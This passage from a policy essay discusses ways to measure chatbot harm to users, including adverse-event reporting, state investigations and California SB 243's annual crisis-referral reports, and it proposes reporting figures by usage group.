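Another proposal is to copy the adverse-event systems that regulators use for medicines. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harm, and the regulator looks for patterns in these reports. A similar system for chatbots could collect reports from users, families, clinicians and companies. It might have recorded Allan Brooks's complaint to OpenAI as a possible injury.

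Such reports help evaluators discover new kinds of harm and build realistic test cases, but they are much less useful for estimating risk because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Suppose heavy users are 1% of all users and account for 30 of 100 reports. They then generate about 42 times as many reports per person as other users. But if harm to a heavy user is five times as likely to be reported, perhaps because the transcript is more striking, their risk is only about 8.5 times as high.

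A reporting form could reduce this problem by including questions about how long the person had used the chatbot, how much they used it in the previous month, whether memory was on and which model replied. With the person's consent, companies could check the answers against their records. Regulators would still need the number of users in each group to calculate rates from the reports.

Government investigators can also obtain records that a company would not publish. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several American states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety. But investigators usually want to know whether a company broke the law, and researchers may never see the evidence.

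### Reporting under California's SB 243

California Legislature's *CA SB243* creates a narrower reporting duty for companion chatbots. With some exceptions, it applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. The law also lets people sue if a company's failure to comply injures them.

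Each report must state how many times the company referred users to crisis services in the previous year. It must also describe how the company detects and responds to suicidal thoughts, and how it prevents its chatbot from producing content about suicide. The law firm ZwillGen notes that companies must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, which suggests that keyword searches will not be enough.

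The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in danger, because the company has improved its detection, or because the chatbot has more users. It also won't show whether a few people received many of the referrals. The reports can't include personal information, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains, but companies could show this without identifying anyone by also reporting how many different users received referrals.

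An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, also required regular audits by independent third parties, but the enacted law does not. Auditors could have checked whether a company's detector missed people, which a count of referrals can't show.

A more useful annual report would divide users into a few broad groups by messages per month and length of use. For each group, it would give the number of users, the number who received a crisis referral and the failure rate in the company's safety tests. Groups of at least several thousand people would protect privacy reasonably well. These figures would be enough to compare risk between light and heavy users, although the company would still have to review a sample of cases by hand to estimate how many its detector had missed.
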